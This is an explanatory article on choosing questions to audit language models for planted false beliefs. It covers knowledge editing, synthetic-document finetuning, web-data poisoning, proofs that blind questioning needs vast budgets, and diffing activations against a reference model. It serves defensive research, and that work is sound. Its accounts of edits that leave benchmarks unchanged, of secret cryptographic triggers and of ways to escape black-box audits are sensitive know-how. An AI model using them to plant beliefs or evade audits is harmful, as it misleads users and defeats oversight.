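# Choosing which questions to ask when auditing a language model for planted falsehoods

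## What a planted falsehood is and how far it spreads

Large language models answer factual questions from their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A *planted falsehood* is a specific false belief that someone has deliberately put into a model by changing its weights or part of its training data. Planting one can leave the model's other answers almost exactly as they were.

Auditors looking for a planted falsehood do not know its subject at the start, so most of their work is choosing what to ask. If the false claim is about baking cakes, questions about cakes and ovens may reveal it, but questions about chemistry or the French Revolution will not, no matter how many the auditors ask.

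"Belief" is shorthand for a pattern in a model's behaviour. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) measures it using questions with one true and one false answer. For each question, it computes log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question), where each term is summed over the answer's tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). A result below zero means that the model gives the false answer a higher probability. A planted falsehood can be shallow or deep by the stricter standard of *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which counts a belief as deep when the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents things it learned in ordinary training.

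The definition excludes several related problems. Ordinary errors are not planted; they occur when the training text is thin or contradictory and the model fills the gap. Outdated knowledge was true when people wrote the training text. A general bad disposition, such as prejudice or a readiness to help with crimes, shows up across many topics, so a modest sample of questions will usually find it. This last distinction is not completely sharp. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted single biased sentences in Llama 3 8B and saw bias scores rise in categories that the sentences never mentioned. A false claim about oven temperatures is hard to find because it is much narrower than a general disposition.

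That oven claim is a useful running example. It comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained a model to treat 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes instead of the real 350°F.

### Editing a stored fact

A *knowledge edit* changes a model's weights to replace one stored fact with another. Researchers write the fact as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. The edit keeps s and r but replaces o with a new object o*. For example, (cakes, standard baking temperature, 350°F) becomes (cakes, standard baking temperature, 450°F).

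The method depends on knowing roughly where a model stores its facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL on a thousand factual statements normally, then with noise over the subject's name, and then with the same noise but one internal state restored to its clean value. Restoring a state near the end of the computation brought back the right answer, as expected. More surprisingly, restoring a state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, also helped recover it. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time.

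They then treated one weight matrix W in such a block as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, goes in and stands for the subject; a vector v = Wk, the value, comes out and carries what the model has stored about that subject. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), works in three steps. It computes a key k* for the subject by averaging over short random lead-in texts. It searches for a value v* that makes the model produce the new object, with a penalty for disturbing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. Finally it changes the matrix so that k* retrieves v*:

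Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is "rank-one", meaning that it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. For any key k, it changes the output by Λ times the single number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. When k = k*, the output becomes exactly v*. If k has little in common with k*, that number is near zero and the output barely changes. The edited model therefore places the Space Needle in Paris and, ideally, still places the rest of Seattle where it did before.

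*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the idea to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), MEMIT spreads one calculated change over several layers, solving a least-squares problem in each layer to balance keeping the old values for old keys with storing the new values for new keys.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) nearly guarantees that an edit leaves a chosen set of other facts unchanged. The method collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and passes the weight change Δ through a projection P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. If W is the original weight matrix, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the edited layer returns the same output as before for every protected fact. An auditor who asks about those facts will therefore find almost no trace of the edit.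 In practice the protection is approximate. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the score for leaving other facts alone had dropped from 89.5 to 67.9. But someone planting one falsehood needs only a single edit and can expect far less damage to other facts.

Editing also takes little data or time. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers built these tools to update outdated facts, that most need only one example per fact, and that MEMIT takes just under three minutes to change ten facts in a model with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary finetuning (further training on new examples) typically needs hundreds of examples or more. They add that anyone can download a model from a sharing platform, alter it and upload it again, with no check on what changed.

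An edit can plant a falsehood in a model without making it worse at predicting ordinary text. In *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) tested 1,038 false biomedical statements on GPT-J-6B, such as the claim that insulin treats low blood sugar. Each attack altered 1.1% of the weights. Before the attacks, the model rated the false completion as more likely than the true one in 2.4% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 99.7% of cases, and in 95.0% when the prompt was rephrased. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, was 7.82 both before and after.

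Chen and colleagues used ROME edits to plant claims such as "Vaccines contain microchips" in five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 45% and 90% of answers to a direct question then matched the planted claim. The edits succeeded for obscure technical claims in 52% to 83% of cases. The researchers also ran four standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning on Llama 3 8B. The score on a test of yes-or-no questions changed most, falling from 62.4% to 61.1%, and the other three scores changed by less than a point. Running the usual benchmarks on a downloaded model would therefore not reveal the edit.

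### Training on synthetic documents

*Synthetic document finetuning* (SDF) trains the model further on a large number of generated documents that treat the chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues start with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A second language model then proposes types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and specific documents within each type. It writes these documents and revises them once.

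The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The trainers mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a marker tag at the start of each synthetic document. Both measures are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim at every opportunity. The documents cost about $80 per claim to generate with the model the trainers mostly used and $16 with a cheaper one. Belief in the claim typically appears with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

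An edit changes a single association, while SDF builds a supporting story around the claim. In the cake case, the documents also say that professional bakers use frozen butter, a quarter-cup of vanilla extract, and olive oil, vinegar and boiling water in the batter. An auditor could find any of these details before the one about oven temperature.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can poison a model without having access to it. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs mostly on text crawled from the open web, where anyone can write. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left under a web page would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text,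 and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Together, these figures imply that an attacker would succeed on about 0.13% of the pages tried. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. At a 0.13% success rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which a script could do.

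Text planted in the training data may have little effect on the finished model. The same researchers trained small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, on text seeded with praise for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the praise made up 0.01% of the training tokens, the largest model favoured the praised company in 71.2% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, removed most of the difference, leaving 54.6% against 51.3%. The experiment tested brand preferences, which are an easier target than a single fact, and the models were very small by present standards. Web comments remain unproven as a way to put one precise falsehood into a finished assistant.

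Planted falsehoods have more effect when they are concentrated in the training data. Churina and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on a corpus containing only statements about 52 items, and varied the share that were false. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when one statement in ten was false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when nine in ten or more were. A company that updates its model on new text would normally dilute any falsehood far more than this, so the experiment better represents an attack by an insider who controls the update than one by an outsider trying to get text into it.

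### Twenty-four false facts

Much of the evidence on how planted falsehoods behave comes from models that Slocum and colleagues built. Each is a *test model*, which has a known planted change that researchers can use to score audit methods. Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false facts and sorted them by how plausible each would be to a model before it was planted.

| Class | Facts | Example | What the claim contradicts |
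|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic scientific or historical knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of recent events in the training text |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025 never took effect | Nothing the model has read |

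A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. The egregious class includes the cake claim, the claim that bees break the sound barrier, and the claim that Western intelligence made up the Berlin Wall, although a reader who does not bake might well fail to notice that the cake claim is false.

They implanted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, by prompting, editing or SDF. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), and they kept the most effective one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit and broke each universe context into single-sentence claims. Prompting is a baseline here and doesn't meet the definition of a planted falsehood, because the claim is in the instructions and disappears when they are removed.

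SDF often produced beliefs that carried over to related tasks and persisted when challenged, though the egregious facts produced the weakest beliefs. AlphaEdit tended to implant one aspect of a claim without the rest. The responses of both kinds of model depend heavily on the question. The comparison is somewhat unfair to editing, which its inventors designed for short facts with compact subjects and objects. Editing might be enough for someone who only wants to plant the number 450.

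### Footprint, sensitivity and hit rate

The *footprint* of a planted falsehood is the set of questions whose answers it changes. For a model that has thoroughly absorbed the cake claim, the footprint would include requests like these, of which the last four follow tests that Slocum and colleagues ran:

- What temperature should I set the oven to for a sponge cake?
- Write the control software for a smart oven.
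- Make a web page with an example baking recipe.
- What safety rules about heat should a commercial bakery follow?
- Estimate what a bakery spends each year on maintaining its equipment.

The maintenance estimate belongs on the list because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Questions about the capital of France, the atomic number of gold or the date of an armistice fall outside it. Cases in between have to be tested, such as whether the model now also recommends too high a temperature for bread or roast chicken.

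The footprint of a planted falsehood can be smaller or larger than the set of the claim's logical consequences. When the falsehood is planted by editing the model, the footprint tends to be smaller. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, so editing one can leave the other unchanged. An auditor who asks in the unedited direction then gets the true answer.

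SDF can make a model bring up a planted falsehood in answers to questions that don't ask about it. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that an advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When they asked it how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases in general, it brought up Relyvrio as an example and included invented trial results. The marker tag and the added web pages reduce such intrusions but don't eliminate them. The intrusions enlarge the falsehood's footprint, which helps the auditor. They also make any method look more effective than it is when researchers test it in an *auditing game*, an exercise in which one team plants something in a model and another team, not knowing what it is, tries to find it. Slocum and colleagues warn that the extra prominence can make such games artificially easy.

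*Sensitivity* is the chance that a question inside the footprint gets an answer that shows the falsehood. Asked directly for the oven setting, the cake model can simply answer "450°F". Asked for a maintenance budget, it may give a somewhat higher figure that no reader would question.

The *hit rate* is the chance that one question, drawn by the auditor's method, draws out the planted falsehood. It is a product:

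hit rate = (share of the auditor's questions that fall inside the footprint) × (sensitivity)

Suppose an auditor draws at random from a pool of 10,000 questions, that 20 of them fall inside the cake footprint, and that half of those would produce a telltale answer. The share of questions inside the footprint is 0.002 and the sensitivity is 0.5, so the hit rate is their product, 0.001. The auditor can raise the hit rate by aiming more questions at the footprint, which increases the share, or by wording them better, which increases the sensitivity. *Detection power*, the chance that the audit finds a planted falsehood if there is one, depends on the hit rate and on how many questions the auditor can ask.

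Published belief rates tend to overstate the sensitivity an auditor can expect. Slocum and colleagues gave their grading model descriptions of both the true and the false version, and in most tests they dropped answers it marked as ambiguous. An auditor has no description of the false version and has to count an ambiguous answer as a miss.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor with *black-box access* sees only the model's answers. The auditor can still choose and word questions, check suspicious answers against outside sources, and hand the questioning to an *auditing agent*, a language model that reads the answers and decides what to ask next.

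*Grey-box access* also gives the auditor token probabilities. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, its *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities before choosing a token. With these probabilities, an auditor can compute the difference that Churina and colleagues use, and can notice that 450°F has become a strong runner-up even though the model still answers 350°F. A question can therefore reveal a planted falsehood that doesn't appear in the model's answer. This access helps most once the auditor has candidate answers to compare, so it is more useful for testing a suspicion than for forming one.

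*White-box access* lets the auditor read the model's weights and its *activations*, the vectors of numbers inside the model at a given layer and token. The auditor can look for the marks that an edit leaves in a weight matrix, or train truth probes, small classifiers that predict from activations whether the model treats a statement as true. Either method may suggest which questions to ask.

An auditor may also have a *reference model*, which is a version of the same model from before the suspected change, or the closest trusted substitute. The auditor can then use *model diffing*, which means comparing the two models to find out what changed. This works at every level of access, whether the auditor can see answers, probabilities or weights. It also replaces the question "is this answer false?" with the easier question "is this answer different?", which an auditor can settle without knowing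 the subject.

Whether a clean reference model exists depends largely on how the falsehood got in. If the suspect is a re-uploaded copy of an open model, the official release can serve as the reference. Han and colleagues suggest comparing the two models' hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the weights. A match with a trusted original rules out tampering after release, while a mismatch shows that something changed but not what. If the model went through SDF, the developer may still hold the checkpoint from before the finetuning, though an outside auditor may have to ask for it. If pretraining was poisoned, no clean earlier version ever existed, because the falsehood went in while the model was first learning. The nearest substitute is then a different model, which will disagree with the suspect on many questions for reasons unrelated to tampering.

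## How many questions blind sampling would need

An auditor with no reference model and no idea what the false claim is about can still ask random questions and check the answers. This blind sampling is slow, but the number of questions it needs is easy to calculate, which makes it a useful baseline for every other method. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises the planted falsehood on seeing it, which is optimistic because a long audit also turns up many ordinary mistakes.

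### Independent questions

Suppose that every question has the same chance p of drawing out the falsehood, independently of the others. This p is the hit rate. One question misses with probability 1 − p, so n questions all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the detection power is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the confidence C that the auditor wants, and solving for n, gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

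where ln is the natural logarithm and the auditor rounds up. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, an auditor who wants 95% confidence needs roughly 3/p questions.

The cake audit described earlier had a hit rate of 1 in 1,000. Dividing ln(0.05) = −2.99573 by ln(0.999) = −0.0010005 gives 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 questions. At a hit rate of one in a million, the auditor needs 2,995,731 questions, or about 3 million.

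The number of questions needed grows much less with extra confidence than with a lower hit rate. At a hit rate of 1 in 1,000, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the count from 2,995 to 4,603. Halving the chance of a miss adds only about 693 questions, but the count doubles if the hit rate is halved.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, does the same calculation for hidden "triggers", inputs on which an otherwise safe model behaves badly. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the paper gets 2,996 questions, one more than necessary, because it approximates ln(1 − p) as −p. It also gives the average number of questions needed to find the first trigger, which is 1/p, or 1,000 here. That is too few to plan an audit around, because an auditor who stops after 1,000 questions has only a 63% chance of having found a trigger.

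Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n, which is the auditor's equation solved for p instead of n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, reports that the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and also works for subgroups such as one age band.

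The subgroup version shows how thin a broad audit is. If an auditor spreads 3,000 questions evenly over 100 subjects, each subject gets 30, and 30 clean answers leave room for a hit rate of about 10% within that subject. (How likely it is that the model is clean is a separate matter, because that also depends on how likely a planted falsehood was to begin with.)

### A finite list of questions

Now suppose the auditor has a list of N = 100 million questions and never asks the same one twice. If the footprint is a single question, and that question always reveals the falsehood, the chance of having asked it after n questions is n/N. The auditor must ask 95 million questions for 95% confidence. Drawing at random with repeats allowed would take about 300 million draws, because many would repeat earlier questions.

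A larger footprint changes the picture quickly. If K questions lie inside it, the chance of missing all of them is very nearly (1 − n/N)ᴷ as long as K is a tiny part of the list. Setting this to 0.05 gives

n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/K))

With K = 100, the auditor needs 2.95 million questions, almost the same as the 3 million needed for independent draws at a rate of one in a million. Avoiding repeats saves a lot only when the auditor asks a large share of the questions on the list.

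So far we have assumed a sensitivity of 1. If sensitivity is s instead, and the questions miss independently of one another, the number of questions needed becomes n/s. The table gives the number needed for 95% detection power when the auditor asks each question at most once.

| Questions in the footprint | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | Impossible (50% at most) | Impossible (10% at most) |
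| 10 | 25.9 million | 51.8 million | Impossible (65% at most) |
| 100 | 2.95 million | 5.9 million | 29.5 million |
| 1,000 | 299,000 | 598,000 | 2.99 million |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 59,900 | 300,000 |

For the impossible entries, even asking every question on the list once isn't enough. Doing so gives a detection power of 1 − (1 − s)ᴷ, which is 65% for ten questions with a sensitivity of 0.1.

Repeating a question that missed the falsehood helps only if the model's answer can vary. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a model might answer "450°F" on half of its attempts. At that rate, with a footprint of one question, the auditor needs 4.4 passes through the list, or 440 million questions, for 95% confidence. If the wording always brings out the true answer, the auditor has to reword the question.

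A recent audit method for commercial language models uses similar arithmetic to set its budget in advance. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for gateways (services that pass requests on to other companies' models) that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Their method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings, because models differ in how they fail to be random. It counts a response as a "tell" if it looks untypical of the advertised model. If a fraction ε of requests goes to the substitute, a response is a tell with probability

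(1 − ε)α + εq

where q is the substitute's tell rate and α is the rate of false tells from the real model. A cheap pilot estimates q and α, and from these the auditor works out how many requests are needed before sending any to the suspect gateway.

The tell rate q corresponds to sensitivity. If α were zero, ε were 0.3 and q were 0.5, the hit rate would be 0.15 and 19 requests would give 95% confidence. Real models produce false tells, so the auditor needs to see more tells than chance would explain, which takes more requests. Zhang and colleagues find that the number of requests grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε and only logarithmically as the acceptable miss probability shrinks, as in the simple formula. When a substitute served 30% of requests, the method detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. Those figures cover only pairs of models that the pilot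 had found far enough apart.

An auditor looking for a planted falsehood has a much harder task than the gateway auditor, who can send the same prompt repeatedly because any request might go to the substitute. A planted falsehood affects only particular questions, which may make up one in a million rather than 30%.

### Why a clever order does not help

Without some information about the target, even a good auditor who learns from each answer can't beat these numbers by much.

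Suppose there are N unrelated questions, and the model may give a false answer to any one of them, or to none. "Unrelated" means that a true answer to one question reveals nothing about the others. An adaptive auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers. But until the auditor finds the falsehood, every answer is the true one, which the auditor could have predicted. The auditor could therefore have written the list of questions up to that point before the audit began.

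Suppose this list leaves out question 4,017. A model that is wrong only on that question answers every listed question the same way an honest model would, so the auditor can't tell them apart. The only way to be certain is to ask all N questions.

Accepting 95% confidence instead of certainty barely reduces the number of questions needed. If the attacker plants the false answer at random among N questions, any list of n questions has probability n/N of including it, however the auditor chose the list, so 95% confidence requires asking 95% of the questions. An auditor who asks in random order has the same n/N chance against every attacker, even one who knows the method, and no other order guarantees a better chance.

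A similar argument works for larger footprints. Suppose that, as far as the auditor can tell, every question has the same chance p of producing a hit. The chance that at least one of n questions produces a hit is then at most np, the sum of their separate chances. Srivastava proves this limit for adaptive questioning, using a hash function (a rule that scrambles its inputs) to scatter the triggers without any pattern.

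For 95% confidence, np must be at least 0.95, so the auditor needs at least 0.95/p questions. Blind sampling needs about 3/p, so even the best possible order reduces the number of questions by a factor of at most about three.

An auditor can get that saving if the footprint is neatly clumped. For example, if the 100 million questions fall into a million subjects of 100 questions each, and the falsehood changes every answer on one subject and no others, the auditor needs only one question per subject. Then 950,000 questions give 95% confidence, compared with 2.95 million in random order. The saving disappears with the scattered triggers in Srivastava's construction, because each new question has the same chance p of hitting a trigger, regardless of the questions before it. The detection power is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ again.

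Real footprints lie somewhere in between. They clump by subject, but knowledge edits can leave gaps, for example on reversed questions.

An attacker can also make the hit rate practically zero by tying the bad behaviour to a secret. In another of Srivastava's constructions, each input has two parts, and the trigger fires only if applying a one-way function to one part gives the other. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a key. A random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the length of each part in bits, so at 128 bits no budget would be large enough. The proof assumes that the auditor cannot run the function separately. The falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted have no such trigger and appear in answers to ordinary questions.

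### The star number

The single-exception argument is a case of a general result in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) measures the difficulty of such problems by the *star number*. This is the largest number s for which there are inputs x₁, …, xₛ and classifiers h₀, h₁, …, hₛ such that each hᵢ with i ≥ 1 disagrees with h₀ on xᵢ and agrees with it on the other s − 1 inputs.

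In an audit, h₀ is the honest model, the inputs are questions, and hᵢ is a model with a falsehood planted only on question i. If any one of N answers could be false, the star number is N.

Some problems have a small star number. It is 2 for a cut-off on a number line, where everything below the cut-off gets one label and everything above it gets the other. Moving the cut-off past a distant point also changes the label of every point in between, so one answer settles many others. Finding the last day of news that a model knows about is roughly this kind of problem. If the cut-off is clean, ten questions can locate it among 1,000 days, because each answer rules out half of the remaining days.

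For intervals, where only the points between two ends get a "yes", the star number is infinite, because an interval can be narrow enough to contain one chosen point and miss all the others. If intervals on a line of length 1 must have width at least w, the exception can no longer be confined to a single point. Hanneke and Yang also show that the star number then lies between 2/w, rounded down, and that figure plus two. With a minimum width of 0.01, it is between 200 and 202.

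They prove that, in the worst case, a learner given error-free labels needs at least on the order of min{s, 1/ε} labels, where ε is the share of inputs on which the learner may end up wrong. The 1/ε term appears because a learner who may be wrong on one input in a thousand can ignore any exception rarer than that. Someone looking for a planted falsehood can't ignore such an exception, so ε has to be smaller than 1/N, and the bound is then of order N.

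The more familiar measure of a classifier family's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The honest model and its N single-exception variants have a VC dimension of only 1, because no member has two exceptions. Finding the exception still takes nearly N questions.

### Query complexity in auditing

Most research on how many queries an audit needs is about fairness. These audits usually measure demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often a model's decision is favorable, such as approval for a loan. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies an auditor who knows which family of models a company uses but not which model in that family.

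Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² questions to estimate this difference to within ε, regardless of the number of possible applicants. For an error of 0.05, that is on the order of 400 questions.

Yan and Zhang also ask for a stronger guarantee. After the audit, the company might switch to another model in the family that gives the same answers to all the questions asked. The estimate should still be right. To find the best deterministic auditor (one that makes no random choices) for this task, they define a cost for the set V of models consistent with the answers so far:

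- Cost(V) = 0 if the property differs by at most 2ε across all models in V.
- Otherwise, Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V[x, y]), where V[x, y] is the set of models in V that answer y to question x.

This describes a game in which the auditor picks the question x to minimize the number of questions still needed, and an opponent picks the answer y to maximize it. An auditor who plays this way never needs more than Cost(H) questions, where H is the whole family, and no deterministic auditor can guarantee success with fewer.

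The same recursion applies to planted falsehoods if the property is 1 for a model that holds one and 0 for a model that doesn't. The initial candidates are the honest model and N single-exception variants. The opponent always gives a true answer, because a false one ends the game and a true one removes only one variant. The number of questions still needed falls by one each time until only the honest model is left, so the optimal deterministic auditor has to ask all N questions, as in the direct argument.

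For fairness, by contrast, Yan and Zhang prove that Cost(H) is at most on the order of ln|H|/ε², where |H| is the number of models in the family. The optimal auditor therefore needs at most a logarithmic factor more questions than random sampling. This bound doesn't apply to single exceptions, because it depends on the property being an average over many inputs.

In one of their examples, a model may give any pattern of yes/no answers to n inputs, and the auditor wants to estimate the yes-rate to within a quarter. A fixed number of random questions is enough for this with 90% probability, however large n is. A deterministic auditor needs on the order of n questions, and so does anyone who wants protection against a later switch, because in both cases the model could give any answers to the inputs nobody asked about.

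Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, push this further with a theorem they title "No need to aim". If a family can produce any pattern of answers, the largest change in demographic parity that a company could still make after the audit is

2 − (share of group A asked + share of group B asked)

Only the number of people asked from each group matters, so no method of choosing them beats random sampling.

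They also study a "dictionary" model, which stores the answers to m inputs and answers no to everything else. With 1,000 inputs and 500 stored answers, even the best choice of 300 questions allows a change of about 1 on a scale that runs to 2. When the model stores answers to more than 70% of the inputs and the auditor can ask 100 questions, the best choice is no better than a random one.

A dictionary with a memory of one is close to a model with one planted falsehood, a single exception to a known rule. If the 1,000 inputs are split into groups of 300 and 700, the largest possible change in demographic parity under Godinot and colleagues' formula is 1/300 + 1/700, or about 0.005. A fairness auditor could ignore a change that small without asking any questions, but someone looking for the exception would have to ask nearly all 1,000. Results on fairness auditing therefore make finding a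 planted falsehood look easier than it is.

The number of queries needed also depends on what kind of question the auditor may ask. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study queries that take one person from every group and return only the differences between the model's answers. They define a version of the star number for these comparisons and prove that an auditor needs at least on the order of the smaller of that number and 1/(2ε) queries. In one of their cases, the ordinary star number is infinite, so reconstructing the model takes very many queries, but the comparison version is finite.

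### Where savings can come from

The lower bound holds if each question tests one thing, every question is equally likely to be the one that matters, and a true answer gives no information about the rest. An auditor can do much better only by breaking at least one of these conditions.

A planted falsehood usually survives rephrasing, as it did in the medical attacks by Han and colleagues, so the number of questions needed depends on the number of separate claims, which is far smaller than the number of ways to ask about them. A question can also cover several claims. If each question makes the model commit itself on 20 different claims, 5 million questions can cover 100 million claims. The saving is smaller if the model is less likely to state the falsehood in a long answer than in a short one.

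Knowing something about the likely target can save far more questions. Suppose a falsehood affects only one of the 100 million questions, and the auditor has good reason to think there is a 50% chance that it is among a particular 10,000. Asking those 10,000 gives a 50% chance of finding it, whereas asking 10,000 random questions gives a 0.01% chance. The saving depends on how accurate the guess is, and an attacker who knows the auditor's priorities can plant the falsehood elsewhere.

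Finally, the auditor can use evidence other than answers, such as file hashes, token probabilities or the model's internal state. Srivastava analyses a probe that predicts from the internal state whether a trigger is active. Its quality is γ = (rate of correct alarms) + (rate of correct all-clears) − 1. To estimate the risk in everyday use to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η, it is enough to have

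(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

samples. The rarity of triggers in the auditor's own questions does not appear in the formula. With γ = 0.8, r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, it gives about 62,000 samples, which have to come from real use as well as from testing.

This helps when triggers are rare in tests but common in use. It helps little with a falsehood that affects one question in a million everywhere, because an estimate accurate to five percentage points is too coarse to detect it, and tightening r to one in a million would multiply the number of samples by 2.5 billion. Internal evidence is then more useful to an auditor when it suggests a subject to ask about. If asking about that subject raises the hit rate from one in a million to one in ten, the number of questions needed for 95% confidence falls from 3 million to 29.

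## Comparing the model with an earlier version to find the altered topic

An auditor can use a reference model to find a subject to ask about before the questioning starts. Suppose someone trains a model further on thousands of documents about baking cakes at 450°F. The model's activations and token probabilities shift slightly towards baking on all kinds of text, even text about football or tax law. The shift is usually too small to change an answer. But if the auditor runs the same text through both models and subtracts one result from the other, most of what the models share cancels out, and what remains often points to baking.

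### Subtracting activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method that they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It needs white-box access to both models. The auditor runs 10,000 pieces of random web text through each model and records the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions j, the auditor computes

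δ̄ⱼ = average over all texts of (hⱼ in the suspect − hⱼ in the reference)

where hⱼ is the activation at position j. Averaging over thousands of unrelated texts cancels whatever depends on a particular text and leaves any constant lean towards one subject.

The five averages are long lists of numbers, so the auditor has to turn them into words. The quickest way is the logit lens, which treats δ̄ as if it were the output of the model's last layer. The auditor applies the model's final normalisation and then its output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and reads the highest-scoring tokens.

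Patchscope usually gives clearer results. The auditor writes a prompt with a copying pattern, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. At the question mark, the auditor replaces the model's activation with λδ̄, where λ is a scaling factor. The model continues the pattern as if the vector were a token to copy, so the tokens it predicts show which words the vector resembles. Minder and colleagues repeat this with three different sets of example words, keep only tokens that rank highly in all three, and have a language model pick the λ that gives the most coherent set of tokens.

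The auditor can also steer the suspect model by adding αδ̄ to its activations at every token while it answers ordinary requests. The auditor searches for the largest α at which at least eight out of ten answers still make sense. When Minder and colleagues steered a small model trained on the cake documents and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". The top Patchscope token for the same model was "Culinary".

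### Five false facts in four models

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 models, 20 of which contain planted falsehoods. Researchers have since reused these 20 to compare other methods. The 20 models come from training four models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B) separately on each of five sets of synthetic documents. Four sets contain claims described earlier, about cakes, the Kansas abortion vote, Roman concrete and the approval of the drug Relyvrio. The fifth makes false claims about the comment "ignore below" in computer code. Each set contains between 5 and 15 key details.

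The remaining 13 models have other kinds of planted changes. Six were trained on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six play a guessing game with a secret word, and one developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

The researchers tested whether the ADL output helps an auditor by giving it to an agent built on GPT-5 and asking what the altered model had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of questions to that model and its earlier version. Other agents had only the two models' answers, including ordinary answers to the 20 requests used for steering. A grader scored each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, an agent earned a 2 for naming the core topic and needed specific details to score higher.

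| Agent | Questions allowed | Graded 2 or more | Graded 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL output | 5 | 91% of models | 30% |
| With ADL output | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The middle row matters most for choosing questions. Without asking any questions, the agent identified the broad subject of the change in about four in five models. But the percentages cover all 33 models, some of which are much easier to audit than a model with a planted false fact. The guessing-game models, for example, openly describe the game to the user, and even the chat-only agents did very well on them.

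ADL also worked with an older reference. For the five false facts in two of the models, the researchers replaced the chat model with the version from before chat training, so the difference also included everything the model had learned in that training. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. An auditor who can get only the original pretrained model may therefore still be able to use it as the reference, at least if the false documents came last in training and were all about one subject.

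### Amplifying the difference while the model writes

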